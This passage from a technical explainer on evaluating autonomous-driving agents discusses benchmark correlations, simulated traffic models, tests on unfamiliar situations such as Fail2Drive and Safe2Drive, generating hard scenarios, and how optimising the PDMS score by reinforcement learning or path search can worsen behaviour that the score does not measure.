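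The study attributes SafeDrive's low Driving Score to caution, which can lead to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful, because the eight Driving Scores follow Bench2Drive's convention of reporting speed separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two agents that overtook it in Driving Score. Caution could still have hurt it in longer drives, for example if it waited too long for a gap in traffic, but its infractions and unfinished routes would be better evidence of that.

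With only eight agents, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the PDMS correlation, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the three could easily change with more agents. In the study, multiplying the scores for collision avoidance, staying on the road and progress gives the same correlation as PDMS, 0.90, and so does adding just the last two. Eight agents are too few to show which formula is best.

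Chance also affects the Driving Scores, since most come from single runs and some gaps between agents are smaller than the usual 5-point variation. VADv2 leads Hydra-NeXt by 2.3 points, and WoTE leads Hydra-MDP by 1.8. If the order within each pair were reversed, the correlation would fall to 0.86.

The eight agents differ in sensors, network size and training data, and the two scores in a single row may come from different trained networks. For example, UniAD's PDMS comes from the version that Dauner and colleagues rebuilt for NAVSIM, while its Driving Score comes from driving in CARLA. The correlation is therefore better evidence about which designs tend to do well on both benchmarks than about whether a particular network will.

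### Recomputing the result for displacement error

The study also reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score for seven agents, but the values in its table give a weaker correlation. Rank 1 is the lowest value in each column, and the Driving Scores follow CARLA's convention, which penalises slow driving.

| Agent | Displacement error (m) | Driving Score | Rank difference squared |
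|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 (1) | 37.72 (2) | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 (2) | 52.80 (6) | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 (3) | 39.42 (3) | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 (4) | 65.89 (7) | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 (5) | 39.88 (4) | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 (6) | 42.91 (5) | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 (7) | 23.63 (1) | 36 |

The squares add up to 64, so the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 64/(7 \times 48) = -0.14$. A value of −0.36 would require a sum of 76. The study's conclusion still holds, since neither value is statistically significant with seven agents. The sign of the correlation also depends on TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest Driving Score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, meaning agents with larger errors tended to drive better.

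### How the other drivers behave

Interactive tests need a model of the other drivers. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}$$

Here $a$ is the car's maximum acceleration, $v_0$ its target speed and $s^*$ its desired gap, while $\delta$ controls how quickly it stops accelerating near the target speed. Suppose a car is travelling at its target speed when an agent cuts in, leaving half the desired gap. With $a = 1$ m/s², the car's acceleration becomes $1 - 1 - 4 = -4$ m/s², so it brakes firmly and at once. A real driver might instead react late because they are looking at a phone, or speed up to keep the agent out.

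Distelzweig and colleagues built a benchmark to find out how much the choice of traffic matters. They trained one network to control all the cars in a scene, and could make it drive cautiously, normally or aggressively by changing the weights they gave it for things such as speed and comfort. They also used IDM cars, replayed recordings and SMART, a model trained to imitate human drivers.

They then tested planners on 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction. A planner scored zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depended on comfort and lane position. A hybrid of two of these planners usually did best, but the table leaves it out.

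| Planner | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive | IDM | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.3 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| SMART (imitation) | 21.5 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 16.5 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 12.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

All four planners scored higher in aggressive traffic than in cautious traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that hesitant drivers block the road, which is a problem for a planner like PDM-Closed that can't change lanes. The scores may also differ because the simulator removes cars once they reach their goals, and aggressive drivers probably get there sooner.

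The order of these four planners depended on the choice of scenes but not on the kind of traffic, although the traffic changed their scores considerably. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed came first and SMART last in every kind of traffic. An evaluator with limited time may therefore learn more from testing on harder scenes than from adding another model of the other drivers.

The way other traffic behaves can still affect how large one planner's lead over another appears. The planner trained by reinforcement learning was 23.6 points ahead of SMART in aggressive traffic but only 1.1 points ahead when recorded traffic was replayed. The recorded drivers made room for a human driver at a particular place and time, so replay probably favours a planner that imitates humans.

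Test results also depend on whether the agent has met the same kind of traffic in training. The reinforcement-learning planner had trained among copies of itself and almost never caused a collision with them. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and much longer training didn't reliably reduce it. A developer who tested it only among its copies would have greatly overestimated its safety.

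The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists don't react. Its cautious, normal and aggressive drivers make the simulated traffic more varied, but hardly more like human driving. On a standard measure of that resemblance, they scored between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.67 for IDM, 0.74 for SMART and 0.80 for the recordings themselves.

### Choosing a test and combining two

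A good rule is to decide which failure matters and use the simplest test in which it can happen. NAVSIM is enough to test whether an agent detects a parked van in real images and plans a way around it. NAVSIM v2 can show whether the agent recovers from being a metre too far to the left. An evaluator needs an interactive simulator to see whether the agent gets stuck behind the van because it never accepts a gap in the oncoming traffic.

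If several of these failures matter, combining two tests with different weaknesses helps. NAVSIM v2 and Bench2Drive are a sensible pair for agents that use cameras, because NAVSIM v2 has real images but little interaction, and Bench2Drive offers more interaction with artificial images. NAVSIM and nuPlan are a weaker pair because they share recordings and use nearly the same score.

The evaluator can run every agent on the test that takes less compute first and drop only those that do very badly. Keeping only the top three of the eight published agents by PDMS would have retained SafeDrive and excluded VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both drove better on Bench2Drive. The remaining agents need several interactive runs each, ideally with a kind of traffic that none of them trained on. If the 5-point variation on Bench2Drive is a standard deviation, the average of four runs has a standard deviation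 of 2.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 3.5.

It is better not to average the scores from the two tests, because good results on one could hide crashes on the other. An agent that is clearly ahead on both is probably the better driver. If the results conflict, the evaluator should check whether each failure comes from the agent or the test. An agent that repeatedly hits cyclists in either test shouldn't pass unless a fault in the test caused the collisions.

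## Testing on situations absent from training

An agent can do well in an interactive test because it practised the same situations in training. If every work zone in its training had a warning sign and a row of cones, it may have learned to change lanes when it sees a cone, without learning that it mustn't drive into things. A test can't reveal this if its work zones look the same. In *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*, Landymore quotes Andreas Geiger, a driving researcher at the University of Tübingen, who warns that strong benchmark results "may just be strong memorization".

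### New routes with old situations

Testing agents on new roads doesn't test them on new types of situation. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive has 220 new routes but the same 44 types of traffic situation. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Driving Scores for three agents on the old and new routes. SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives from one front camera, rose from 85.07 to 86.55, and TransFuser++ rose from 84.21 to 86.52. AutoMoT fell from 89.68 to 84.32, about as much as scores can vary between runs of the same model. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls Bench2Drive more of a "training" benchmark, because agents also train in its towns.

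To build a test set that is new to the agents, an evaluator needs to know which types of situation, objects and expert manoeuvres they saw in training. The evaluator can then deliberately change one of these. Agents with different training data need separate checks. For example, a deer is new to an agent that learned only from CARLA's standard scenes, but may not be new to one whose vision network was first trained on photographs from the internet.

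### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard situation or an empty road, and the other has the same location and traffic with one deliberate change. The 17 types of change fall into four groups.

| What is new | Example | Correct response | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
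| The behaviour required | Lorries block the whole road | Stop and wait | −54% |
| Something to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle | Pass it | −34% |
| Something to brake for | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Brake | −7% |
| Something harmless | A work zone in another lane | Drive on | −4% |

The score here is the harmonic mean of Driving Score and success rate, $2 \cdot DS \cdot SR/(DS + SR)$, which is zero if the agent completes no route successfully. The averages cover the four learned agents that drove well on the standard routes. The next table gives the results for all seven learned agents and for PDMLite-F2D, a rule-based expert that receives exact positions. PlanT 2.0 also receives exact positions.

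| Agent | Driving Score, standard | Driving Score, changed | Success rate, standard (%) | Success rate, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
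| PDMLite-F2D | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The seven learned agents' success rates fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms. The size of the fall is a poor way to rank agents, because an agent that already scores low can't fall far. TCP's Driving Score, for example, hardly changed, but it was only 24.7 to begin with.

The most striking failure involved a large wall across the road, which in four of the five cases displayed a full-size photograph of a road. The agent had to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removed the wall. The agents scored around 100 on the matching empty road but zero with the wall. In one scene, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. The agents also scored zero when the wall was plain brick, so the photographs can't fully explain the failure. TransFuser++ still drove on, although it also has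 lidar, which doesn't depend on what is printed on a surface.

Smaller changes reveal more about what the agents had learned. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a work zone, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0. When they removed the cones and left the large sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, although it received the exact position of every object. It had apparently learned to respond to cones rather than to whatever blocks the lane.

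These pairs are better evidence of memorisation than the wall is. The wall's partner route is an empty road, so the fall reflects both an unfamiliar obstacle and a harder task. The same is true of the fully blocked road and of pedestrians walking in the lane, which are all in the group with the largest fall. The expert's 95.3% success rate shows that the changed routes are passable, but not how hard they are for an unprepared driver, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert to handle them.

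Tests also need to include harmless changes, since without them an agent could do well by braking for anything unusual. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) compares SimLingo with an agent that was trained further after imitation. That agent scored higher than SimLingo on situations requiring new behaviour (62.0 against 31.2) but lower on harmless ones (80.7 against 86.8).

A situation also stops being new once developers have used it to improve their system. *Fail2Drive*'s rules forbid training on its scenes. Huang and colleagues left their networks unchanged but used the scenes to revise the surrounding software, which decides when driving skills such as passing an obstacle take over from the network. Without this software, AutoMoT had a Driving Score of 74.8 on *Fail2Drive*. It scored 81.3 with the version frozen before the revision and 87.4 with the revised version. The score of 81.3 is better evidence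 of how it handles unfamiliar situations. AutoMoT also improved from 44 to 52 on Longest6, a set of long routes that Huang and colleagues had kept out of development, so the gains didn't come only from memorising the scenes.

### Safe2Drive and its stricter score

Ordinary situations can be hard too. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 scenarios in Bench2Drive's format: 75 with work zones, 10 with jaywalking pedestrians and 15 with hidden road users, such as a child behind a stationary bus. It tested two agents, SimLingo and LEAD, the latter from Nguyen and colleagues' study of the same name. Both scored far lower on these scenarios than on Bench2Drive, and lower still on a new metric, the SafeDriving Score.

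| Test and metric | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Safe2Drive, Driving Score | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Safe2Drive, with added safety penalties | 36.88 | 37.58 |
| Safe2Drive, SafeDriving Score | 11.85 | 15.27 |

The SafeDriving Score keeps the usual penalties but halves a route's score for each collision with a cone, barrel or similar work-zone object. It then applies three further penalties:

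$$DS_{\text{safe}} = DS' \times 0.8^{\,n_1} \times 0.95^{\,n_2} \times 0.9^{\,n_3}$$

$DS'$ is the Driving Score with the harsher work-zone penalty, and $n_1$ is the number of collisions in which the car didn't slow down at all in the 20 frames before impact. The other two exponents count stretches of road on which the car strayed from its proper line by more than the tolerance plus a margin, which is 0.25 metres for $n_2$ and 0.65 metres for $n_3$. A car that finishes its route and drives perfectly except for hitting a barrel without braking scores $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 40$.

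Finally, Sahu and colleagues multiply the average of these scores by the average comfort score. A drive's comfort score is the share of its 20-frame segments in which acceleration, jerk, turning rate and similar quantities all stay within limits. LEAD's comfort score was 0.321, so its SafeDriving Score is $36.88 \times 0.321$, or about 11.8.

The first two rows of the table use the same metric on different situations, while the last three use different metrics on the same drives. LEAD's score fell by 82.85 points in total, of which 54.75 came with the new situations, 3.07 with the added safety penalties and 25.03 with comfort. For SimLingo, the figures are 44.07, 3.42 and 22.31. Points are slightly misleading here because the score is a product, so later reductions apply to a score that is already lower. The new situations multiplied LEAD's score by 0.42, the safety penalties by 0.92 and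 comfort by 0.32. The SafeDriving Score is so low mainly because of jerky driving.

The scores of 94.70 and 11.85 therefore don't show the same agent's safety before and after a harder test. Sahu and colleagues give no SafeDriving Score for the old Bench2Drive routes. If LEAD drove just as jerkily there, its SafeDriving Score could be at most $94.70 \times 0.321$, or about 30.

Even the fall from 94.70 to 39.95 may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The *Safe2Drive* scenarios have no matching standard routes, and Sahu and colleagues report no score for an expert, so some scenarios may be very hard or even impassable. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that LEAD's agent fell much less on the paired routes of *Fail2Drive*, from 90.2 to 79.5. Work zones might be a particular weakness of LEAD's, but the comparison is a reason for caution about attributing the whole fall to unfamiliarity.

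An evaluator needs to check whether a collision was avoidable. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night, and SimLingo hits the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child comes into view. At a steady 35.9 km/h, the car covers about 6.5 metres in that time. Stopping under hard braking at 8 m/s² would take 6.2 metres, so the car could not stop in time even with a reaction time of a tenth of a second. If SimLingo made a mistake, it was approaching too fast for the conditions. LEAD has 1.2 seconds, alternates between braking and accelerating, and hits the child at 20.7 km/h, which is much clearer evidence of bad driving.

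### Writing, mining and generating hard situations

Evaluators can write hard situations by hand, find them in recordings, or have an algorithm search for ones that make an agent fail. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) divide the methods similarly in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*.

Designers wrote the scenes in *Fail2Drive* and *Safe2Drive* by hand, so they knew what each one was meant to test, which makes a failure easier to interpret. But they can only include dangers they think of, and their choice of scenes affects the result. Most *Safe2Drive* scenes are work zones, where LEAD scored 39 and SimLingo 33. In scenes with hidden road users, LEAD scored 44 and SimLingo 70. SimLingo leads by only about 1 point overall, but it would lead by about 12 if the benchmark's three kinds of situation counted equally.

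Recorded scenes really happened, and they include combinations that a designer might never consider. The Waymo end-to-end dataset, for example, collects rare situations from real driving. But dangerous moments are scarce in ordinary traffic, and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this imbalance also makes it hard to train generators on such data. A recorded near miss also shows a danger that a human driver escaped, which may differ from the dangers that cause software to fail.

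Algorithms can produce hard scenes in large numbers. For SafeBench, Xu and colleagues used four methods, including one that searches for the cyclist starting position most likely to cause a crash and one that alters the paths of surrounding vehicles. From 3,140 scenes, they kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four simple agents crashed. Agents ranked differently in these hard scenes than in ordinary traffic. An agent called SAC had the best overall score in ordinary traffic, 0.833, but the worst in the hard scenes, 0.497. Another agent, PPO, was third in ordinary traffic with 0.819 and first in the hard scenes with 0.622.

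This selection can distort a comparison, because the four agents' behaviour helped determine the scenes on which they were compared. If an algorithm searches only for scenes in which agent A fails, agent B will look safer even if it has just as many weaknesses in other scenes. A fair evaluator would either generate the scenes against an agent outside the comparison or search equally hard for every compared agent's weaknesses.

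*FREA* (2024) warns that maximising danger often produces collisions that no driving policy could avoid, so its generator is designed to leave the agent a way to avoid a collision. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the other vehicles to movements that a model of human driving considers likely. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) generates the starting positions instead, looking for realistic arrangements of traffic that are likely to become dangerous.

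### How much rare situations should count

Hardly any driver will ever meet a wall with a road printed on it, so an agent could fail such tests and still be safer in daily traffic than one that passes them. Many of the failures, however, involved ordinary things, such as a missing sign at a work zone or lorries blocking a road. Still, half the routes in *Fail2Drive* contain a deliberate change, far more than a driver would meet on real roads, so the scores don't measure how safe an agent would be in daily traffic.

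Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. If situation $k$ occurs $f_k$ times per kilometre and the agent crashes in a share $p_k$ of cases, then

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_k f_k\, p_k$$

Suppose cars meet a work zone every 100 km and a large animal every 100,000 km. Agent A crashes in 0.1% of work zones and hits 50% of animals, while agent B crashes in 0.2% of work zones and hits 5% of animals. Over a million kilometres, A has $10 + 5 = 15$ crashes and B has $20 + 0.5 = 20.5$. A is safer overall, although it is ten times as likely to hit an animal it meets. On rural roads with ten times as many animals, A would have 60 crashes and B would have 25. Test results therefore have to be weighted by how often each situation occurs where the agent will drive.

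The same idea works within one type of situation, where statisticians call it importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 1,000 cut-ins, but the evaluator runs 100 cut-in tests and makes 50 of them that close. Each crash in a close test then counts as $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ of a crash. If the agent crashes in 20 of the close tests and in none of the others, the estimated crash rate is $20 \times 0.002/100$, or 4 in 10,000 cut-ins. *AuthSim* (2025) describes a system called NADE that combines importance sampling with data from natural traffic.

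Weighting has its own difficulties. In the example of A and B, the result depends on telling a crash rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, but 1,000 simulated work zones would produce only about one crash for A and two for B, too few to distinguish the rates. Xu and colleagues also warn that importance sampling can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems, which could happen if the agent fails in a kind of scene that the evaluator rarely samples. A situation that nobody has thought of gets no weight, so a low risk estimate covers only the situations the evaluator has listed.

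An evaluator can report the weighted crash rate alongside the unweighted results for each type of situation. If an agent drives into every unfamiliar object in its lane, how often elephants appear on the road matters less than how often any unfamiliar object does.

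## Keeping some metrics out of training, and what happens when they are optimised

If an agent's training rewarded the score that a test reports, a high score is weaker evidence of good driving, even when every scene in the test is new to the agent. To find out what else the training changed, an evaluator needs held-out metrics, which played no part in building the agent.

### How benchmark scores became targets

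NAVSIM's designers introduced PDMS to compare agents, but developers soon began training on it. *Hydra-MDP* (2024), the predecessor of Hydra-MDP++, turned its subscores into a teaching signal. Its designers sampled 700,000 recorded paths, reduced them to as many as 8,192 typical ones, and simulated every typical path in every training scene. Each path then had a subscore for collisions, for staying on the road and so on, and the network learned to predict these from camera and lidar data. On the road, the agent picks the path with the highest value of

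$$w_1\log S^{im} + w_2\log S^{NC} + w_3\log S^{DAC} + w_4\log\left(5S^{TTC} + 2S^{C} + 5S^{EP}\right)$$

where each $S$ is a prediction and $S^{im}$ measures closeness to human driving. If $w_1$ is 0 and the other weights are 1, this is the logarithm of PDMS plus a constant, so the agent chooses its path by its own estimate of the benchmark score. The designers tried many combinations of weights and kept the best. Weighting the predictions raised PDMS from 83.0 to 85.7.

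Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, used PDMS as a reward. Their agent combines a vision-language model with a planner that first learns by imitation. The planner then proposes a group of paths for each training scene, NAVSIM simulates them, and path $i$ receives its PDMS as reward $r_i$. Training makes a path more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

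If four paths score 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, their values of $A$ are about 0.74, 0.49, 0.49 and −1.72, so training mainly steers the planner away from the path that failed. Two paths with the same PDMS get the same $A$, even if one is much smoother. An added imitation loss limits how far the planner drifts from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning raised PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6, and the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 4.9% to 2.2%.

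### Choosing a path is optimisation too

Developers can also optimise a score without further training. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a search called TOAD that runs while the agent drives. It starts from the planner's own path, rates 64 variations in acceleration and turning with a network trained to predict driving quality, keeps the best eight and generates new variations around them. Five rounds of this search raised the EPDMS of a planner called DrivoR from 54.6 to 56.3.

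The rating network makes mistakes, and the more paths a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the network overrates. DrivoR's EPDMS fell to 24.7 when Xu and colleagues used the rating network from a different planner, GTRS. It recovered to 54.2 when they stopped the search early if confidence dropped, and accepted a new path only when DrivoR's own scorer also rated it higher. Even with a suitable network, searching for more than five rounds lowered the true score of another planner, iPad.

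*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by adding 960 candidate paths to the best 64 from each of six planners. The best path in the pool improved by 0.2 to 1.5 PDMS points, but the path a single scorer selected was 1.5 to 1.9 points worse than before. Using two scorers raised the result by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

In these experiments, PDMS and EPDMS could reveal the problem because the search optimised only a prediction of them. When developers optimise PDMS itself, they can't tell from a rise in PDMS whether something else got worse.

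Picking settings by their test results is a slower way to optimise a metric than training on it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they chose configurations using evaluation scenes, and that their gains need confirmation on independent recordings. Xu and colleagues tuned TOAD on a small set of scenes that overlaps with the test set, which the benchmark's designers had approved. An evaluator should count both cases as optimisation, although a few settings give far less room to fit a test than millions of network parameters.

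### Comparing an agent before and after optimisation

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, set out a test for side effects. Let $S$ be the benchmark score and $D$ a separate diagnostic, a measure of some behaviour that people care about. The evaluator runs the agent before and after optimisation on the same scenes and compares the changes:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta D = D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}$$

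If $S$ and $D$ both improve, the higher score comes with better driving in the respect that $D$ measures. If $S$ improves but $D$ gets worse, the driving has become worse in a way that the score doesn't reflect.

Earlier checks of the score can't replace this comparison. Most of the imitation-trained agents in the study planned similarly smooth paths, so a score that ignored smoothness could still rank them sensibly. But optimising for the score can produce plans unlike any that these agents made.

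One of the diagnostics is heading jitter. A plan consists of eight points at half-second intervals, and $\theta_i$ is the direction of the segment leading to point $i$. Jitter adds up the changes in turning from one segment to the next:

$$D_{\text{jitter}} = \sum_{i=2}^{7}\left|\theta_{i+1} - 2\theta_i + \theta_{i-1}\right|$$

A straight path and a steady curve both have zero jitter. If the segsments' headings alternate between 0 and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), each of the six terms is 0.2 and the jitter is 1.2.

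Zhu and colleagues compared released versions of several agents on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD, which are built on vision-language models, each have an imitation version and a version refined by reinforcement learning. The study also compared two releases of DiffusionDrive, the second of which used reinforcement learning. The GTRS-Dense versions differ in their teaching signal, and TOAD adds search to DrivoR. Scores run from 0 to 1, and † marks changes that failed at least one of the study's statistical checks.

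| Agent | Change in PDMS | Change in direction compliance | Change in lane keeping | Heading jitter, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | −0.011 | −0.058 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | −0.005 | −0.025 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | −0.001 | −0.012 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | +0.029 | −0.009 | −0.020 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.015 | +0.014 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
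| GTRS-Dense | +0.010 | −0.001† | −0.009 | 0.48 → 0.50† |
| TOAD | +0.001† | −0.003 | −0.008 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

The pattern is clearest in ReCogDrive-2B. Its direction compliance fell from 0.993 to 0.982, more than doubling the shortfall from a perfect score, and its jitter more than tripled.

NoRD shows that optimising PDMS doesn't have to make other behaviour worse. Its developers also used PDMS as the reward, and the agent improved on nearly every metric. It had more room to improve, since its PDMS was only 0.738 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.863 for ReCogDrive-2B. NoRD also has to choose from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, which may prevent erratic plans. Zhu and colleagues mention this explanation but haven't tested it, which would require training the same agent with and without the fixed set.

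### Behaviour that the score leaves out

PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. *Hydra-MDP* lists direction compliance as one of the factors in the score, but leaves it out of its training and results because of an implementation problem.

To test how much driving against traffic affects PDMS, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths in 37 difficult scenes. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side, against the direction of traffic. Both paths avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, made almost the same progress and had identical time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort scores. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.80 metres against the traffic, yet the mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. If direction compliance had multiplied the score, as it does in EPDMS, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.797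 lower.

Because the researchers constructed these paths, the paths show what the score permits rather than how agents actually drive. TOAD gives an example of what can happen when the score is optimised. On the difficult scenes, the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS gained 0.008 in true PDMS after one round of search, but its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's normal safeguards, which favour staying near the original plan, reduced the damage in longer searches.

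Adding the missing behaviour to the target seems to help. When TOAD searched with a version of the score that included direction, average compliance rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on real scenes and from 0.9369 to 0.9388 on artificial ones. The two searches also used different networks and weights, so the difference may have other causes.

### Limits that agents hardly ever reach

A score can include a behaviour and still be insensitive to it. The comfort check in PDMS is pass or fail, and only 410 of the study's 291,504 results (0.14%) failed it. This is partly because the check is faulty. One of its six limits is on sideways acceleration, which the simulator's motion model always sets to zero. For the human driver and both versions of DiffusionDrive, the quantity closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit, so the ride could become much rougher before the score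 changed.

This leaves many different plans with the same score. DiffusionDrive's second version chooses from 800 paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple paths tied for the highest PDMS, about 147 on average. Heading jitter within these ties ranged from 0.43 to 7.29, but the smoother paths scored no higher on PDMS.

Reinforcement learning can make the ride rougher without exceeding the comfort limit. In nuPlan, it raised the closed-loop score of the agent Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889 in non-reactive traffic. The average peak in forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, while the pass rate for comfort did not change reliably. Passengers might not notice such a small increase, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³. The agent's plans also became steadier, and it left the road less often.

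Replacing the limit with a continuous comfort score would solve only part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores on DiffusionDrive's existing plans. The second version kept 65% to 98% of its lead over the first, even though its plans had far more jitter. All three scores, like the original check, measured the simulated car's motion after a controller had smoothed out much of the jitter.

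### What the controller smooths away

NAVSIM's controller follows a plan only approximately, because the simulated car can't turn or accelerate instantly. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

To test how much the score depends on such details, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of DiffusionDrive's second version. They replaced each position between the first and last with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of heading jitter on one set of difficult scenes and 74% on another, but PDMS changed by only −0.003 and +0.007, neither distinguishable from zero. They then evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans without changing the route. This cut the largest change in speed between segments by nearly half,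 and PDMS changed by −0.0002.

This insensitivity isn't necessarily a defect. If a car always uses the same controller, and that controller smooths out a jerky plan, passengers still get a comfortable ride. But a high PDMS is evidence about the planner and controller together, so anyone who wants to use the planner with a different controller needs to test that combination too.

### Gains that reverse in closed loop

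Zhu and colleagues tested how much the controller matters in WorldEngine, a simulator that gives the agent new camera images every half second. They used 288 four-second scenes from a set chosen because another planner had failed in similar situations. Other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Each agent drove once with NAVSIM's controller and once with "playback", which moves the car exactly as planned. The agent's first plan in each scene was the same both times.

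| Agent | PDMS with controller, before and after | PDMS with playback, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Reinforcement learning made both ReCogDrive agents and Qwen-Drive much better with the controller and much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD and TOAD improved under both conditions.

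In Qwen-Drive's reversal, the harm appears when the agent plans repeatedly and each plan starts from the result of the one before. Jerky individual plans don't explain it. When the researchers kept the agent's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the refined version's score by only −0.005.

Qwen-Drive's speeds show how this can happen. Suppose one plan has the car travelling at 8 m/s after half a second and 7 m/s after a full second. The car reaches 8 m/s in playback, and the agent plans again. If the new plan has it travelling at 10 m/s half a second later, the car speeds up by 2 m/s, although the earlier plan was to slow down by 1 m/s. The change in speed is the planned change plus the revision from 7 to 10 m/s, $-1 + 3 = 2$.

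In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the refined agent's plans included slowing down in that second half-second. But new plans raised the speed planned for the same moment by an average of 2.2 m/s. All seven revisions were upward in 196 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation version. In one example, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. With the controller, the average revision was 0.6 m/s. The revisions fit the drop in score well, but Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that they caused it.

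These results show that a large gain with one controller can depend on that controller, at least in short, difficult scenes without reactive traffic. They don't mean that Qwen-Drive would leave real roads this often, because playback doesn't simulate a car's motion realistically. The controller condition is probably closer to reality.

NAVSIM v2's two-stage test supported a milder version of the same conclusion. EPDMS changed by −0.008 for ReCogDrive-2B, −0.008 for ReCogDrive-8B and +0.003 for Qwen-Drive, all indistinguishable from zero. These agents stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their successive plans were less consistent with each other. NoRD kept a gain of 0.079.

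### A procedure, applied to ReCogDrive-2B

An evaluator should begin by listing every metric the developers used to train the agent, tune its settings, choose the final version or rank candidate paths. Training losses and rewards are easy to identify, but developers may have to supply the other metrics, since a network's parameters don't reveal which versions they discarded.

The published method for ReCogDrive-2B trains with an imitation loss and uses PDMS as the reward. All five parts of PDMS are therefore optimised metrics: at-fault collisions, staying on the road, TTC, progress and comfort.

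The evaluator then sorts the available metrics into three groups. Optimised metrics are those on the list. Related metrics overlap heavily with an optimised one, so they tend to rise with it. Held-out metrics measure something else. In the table, higher is better for the first five metrics and lower for the last three.

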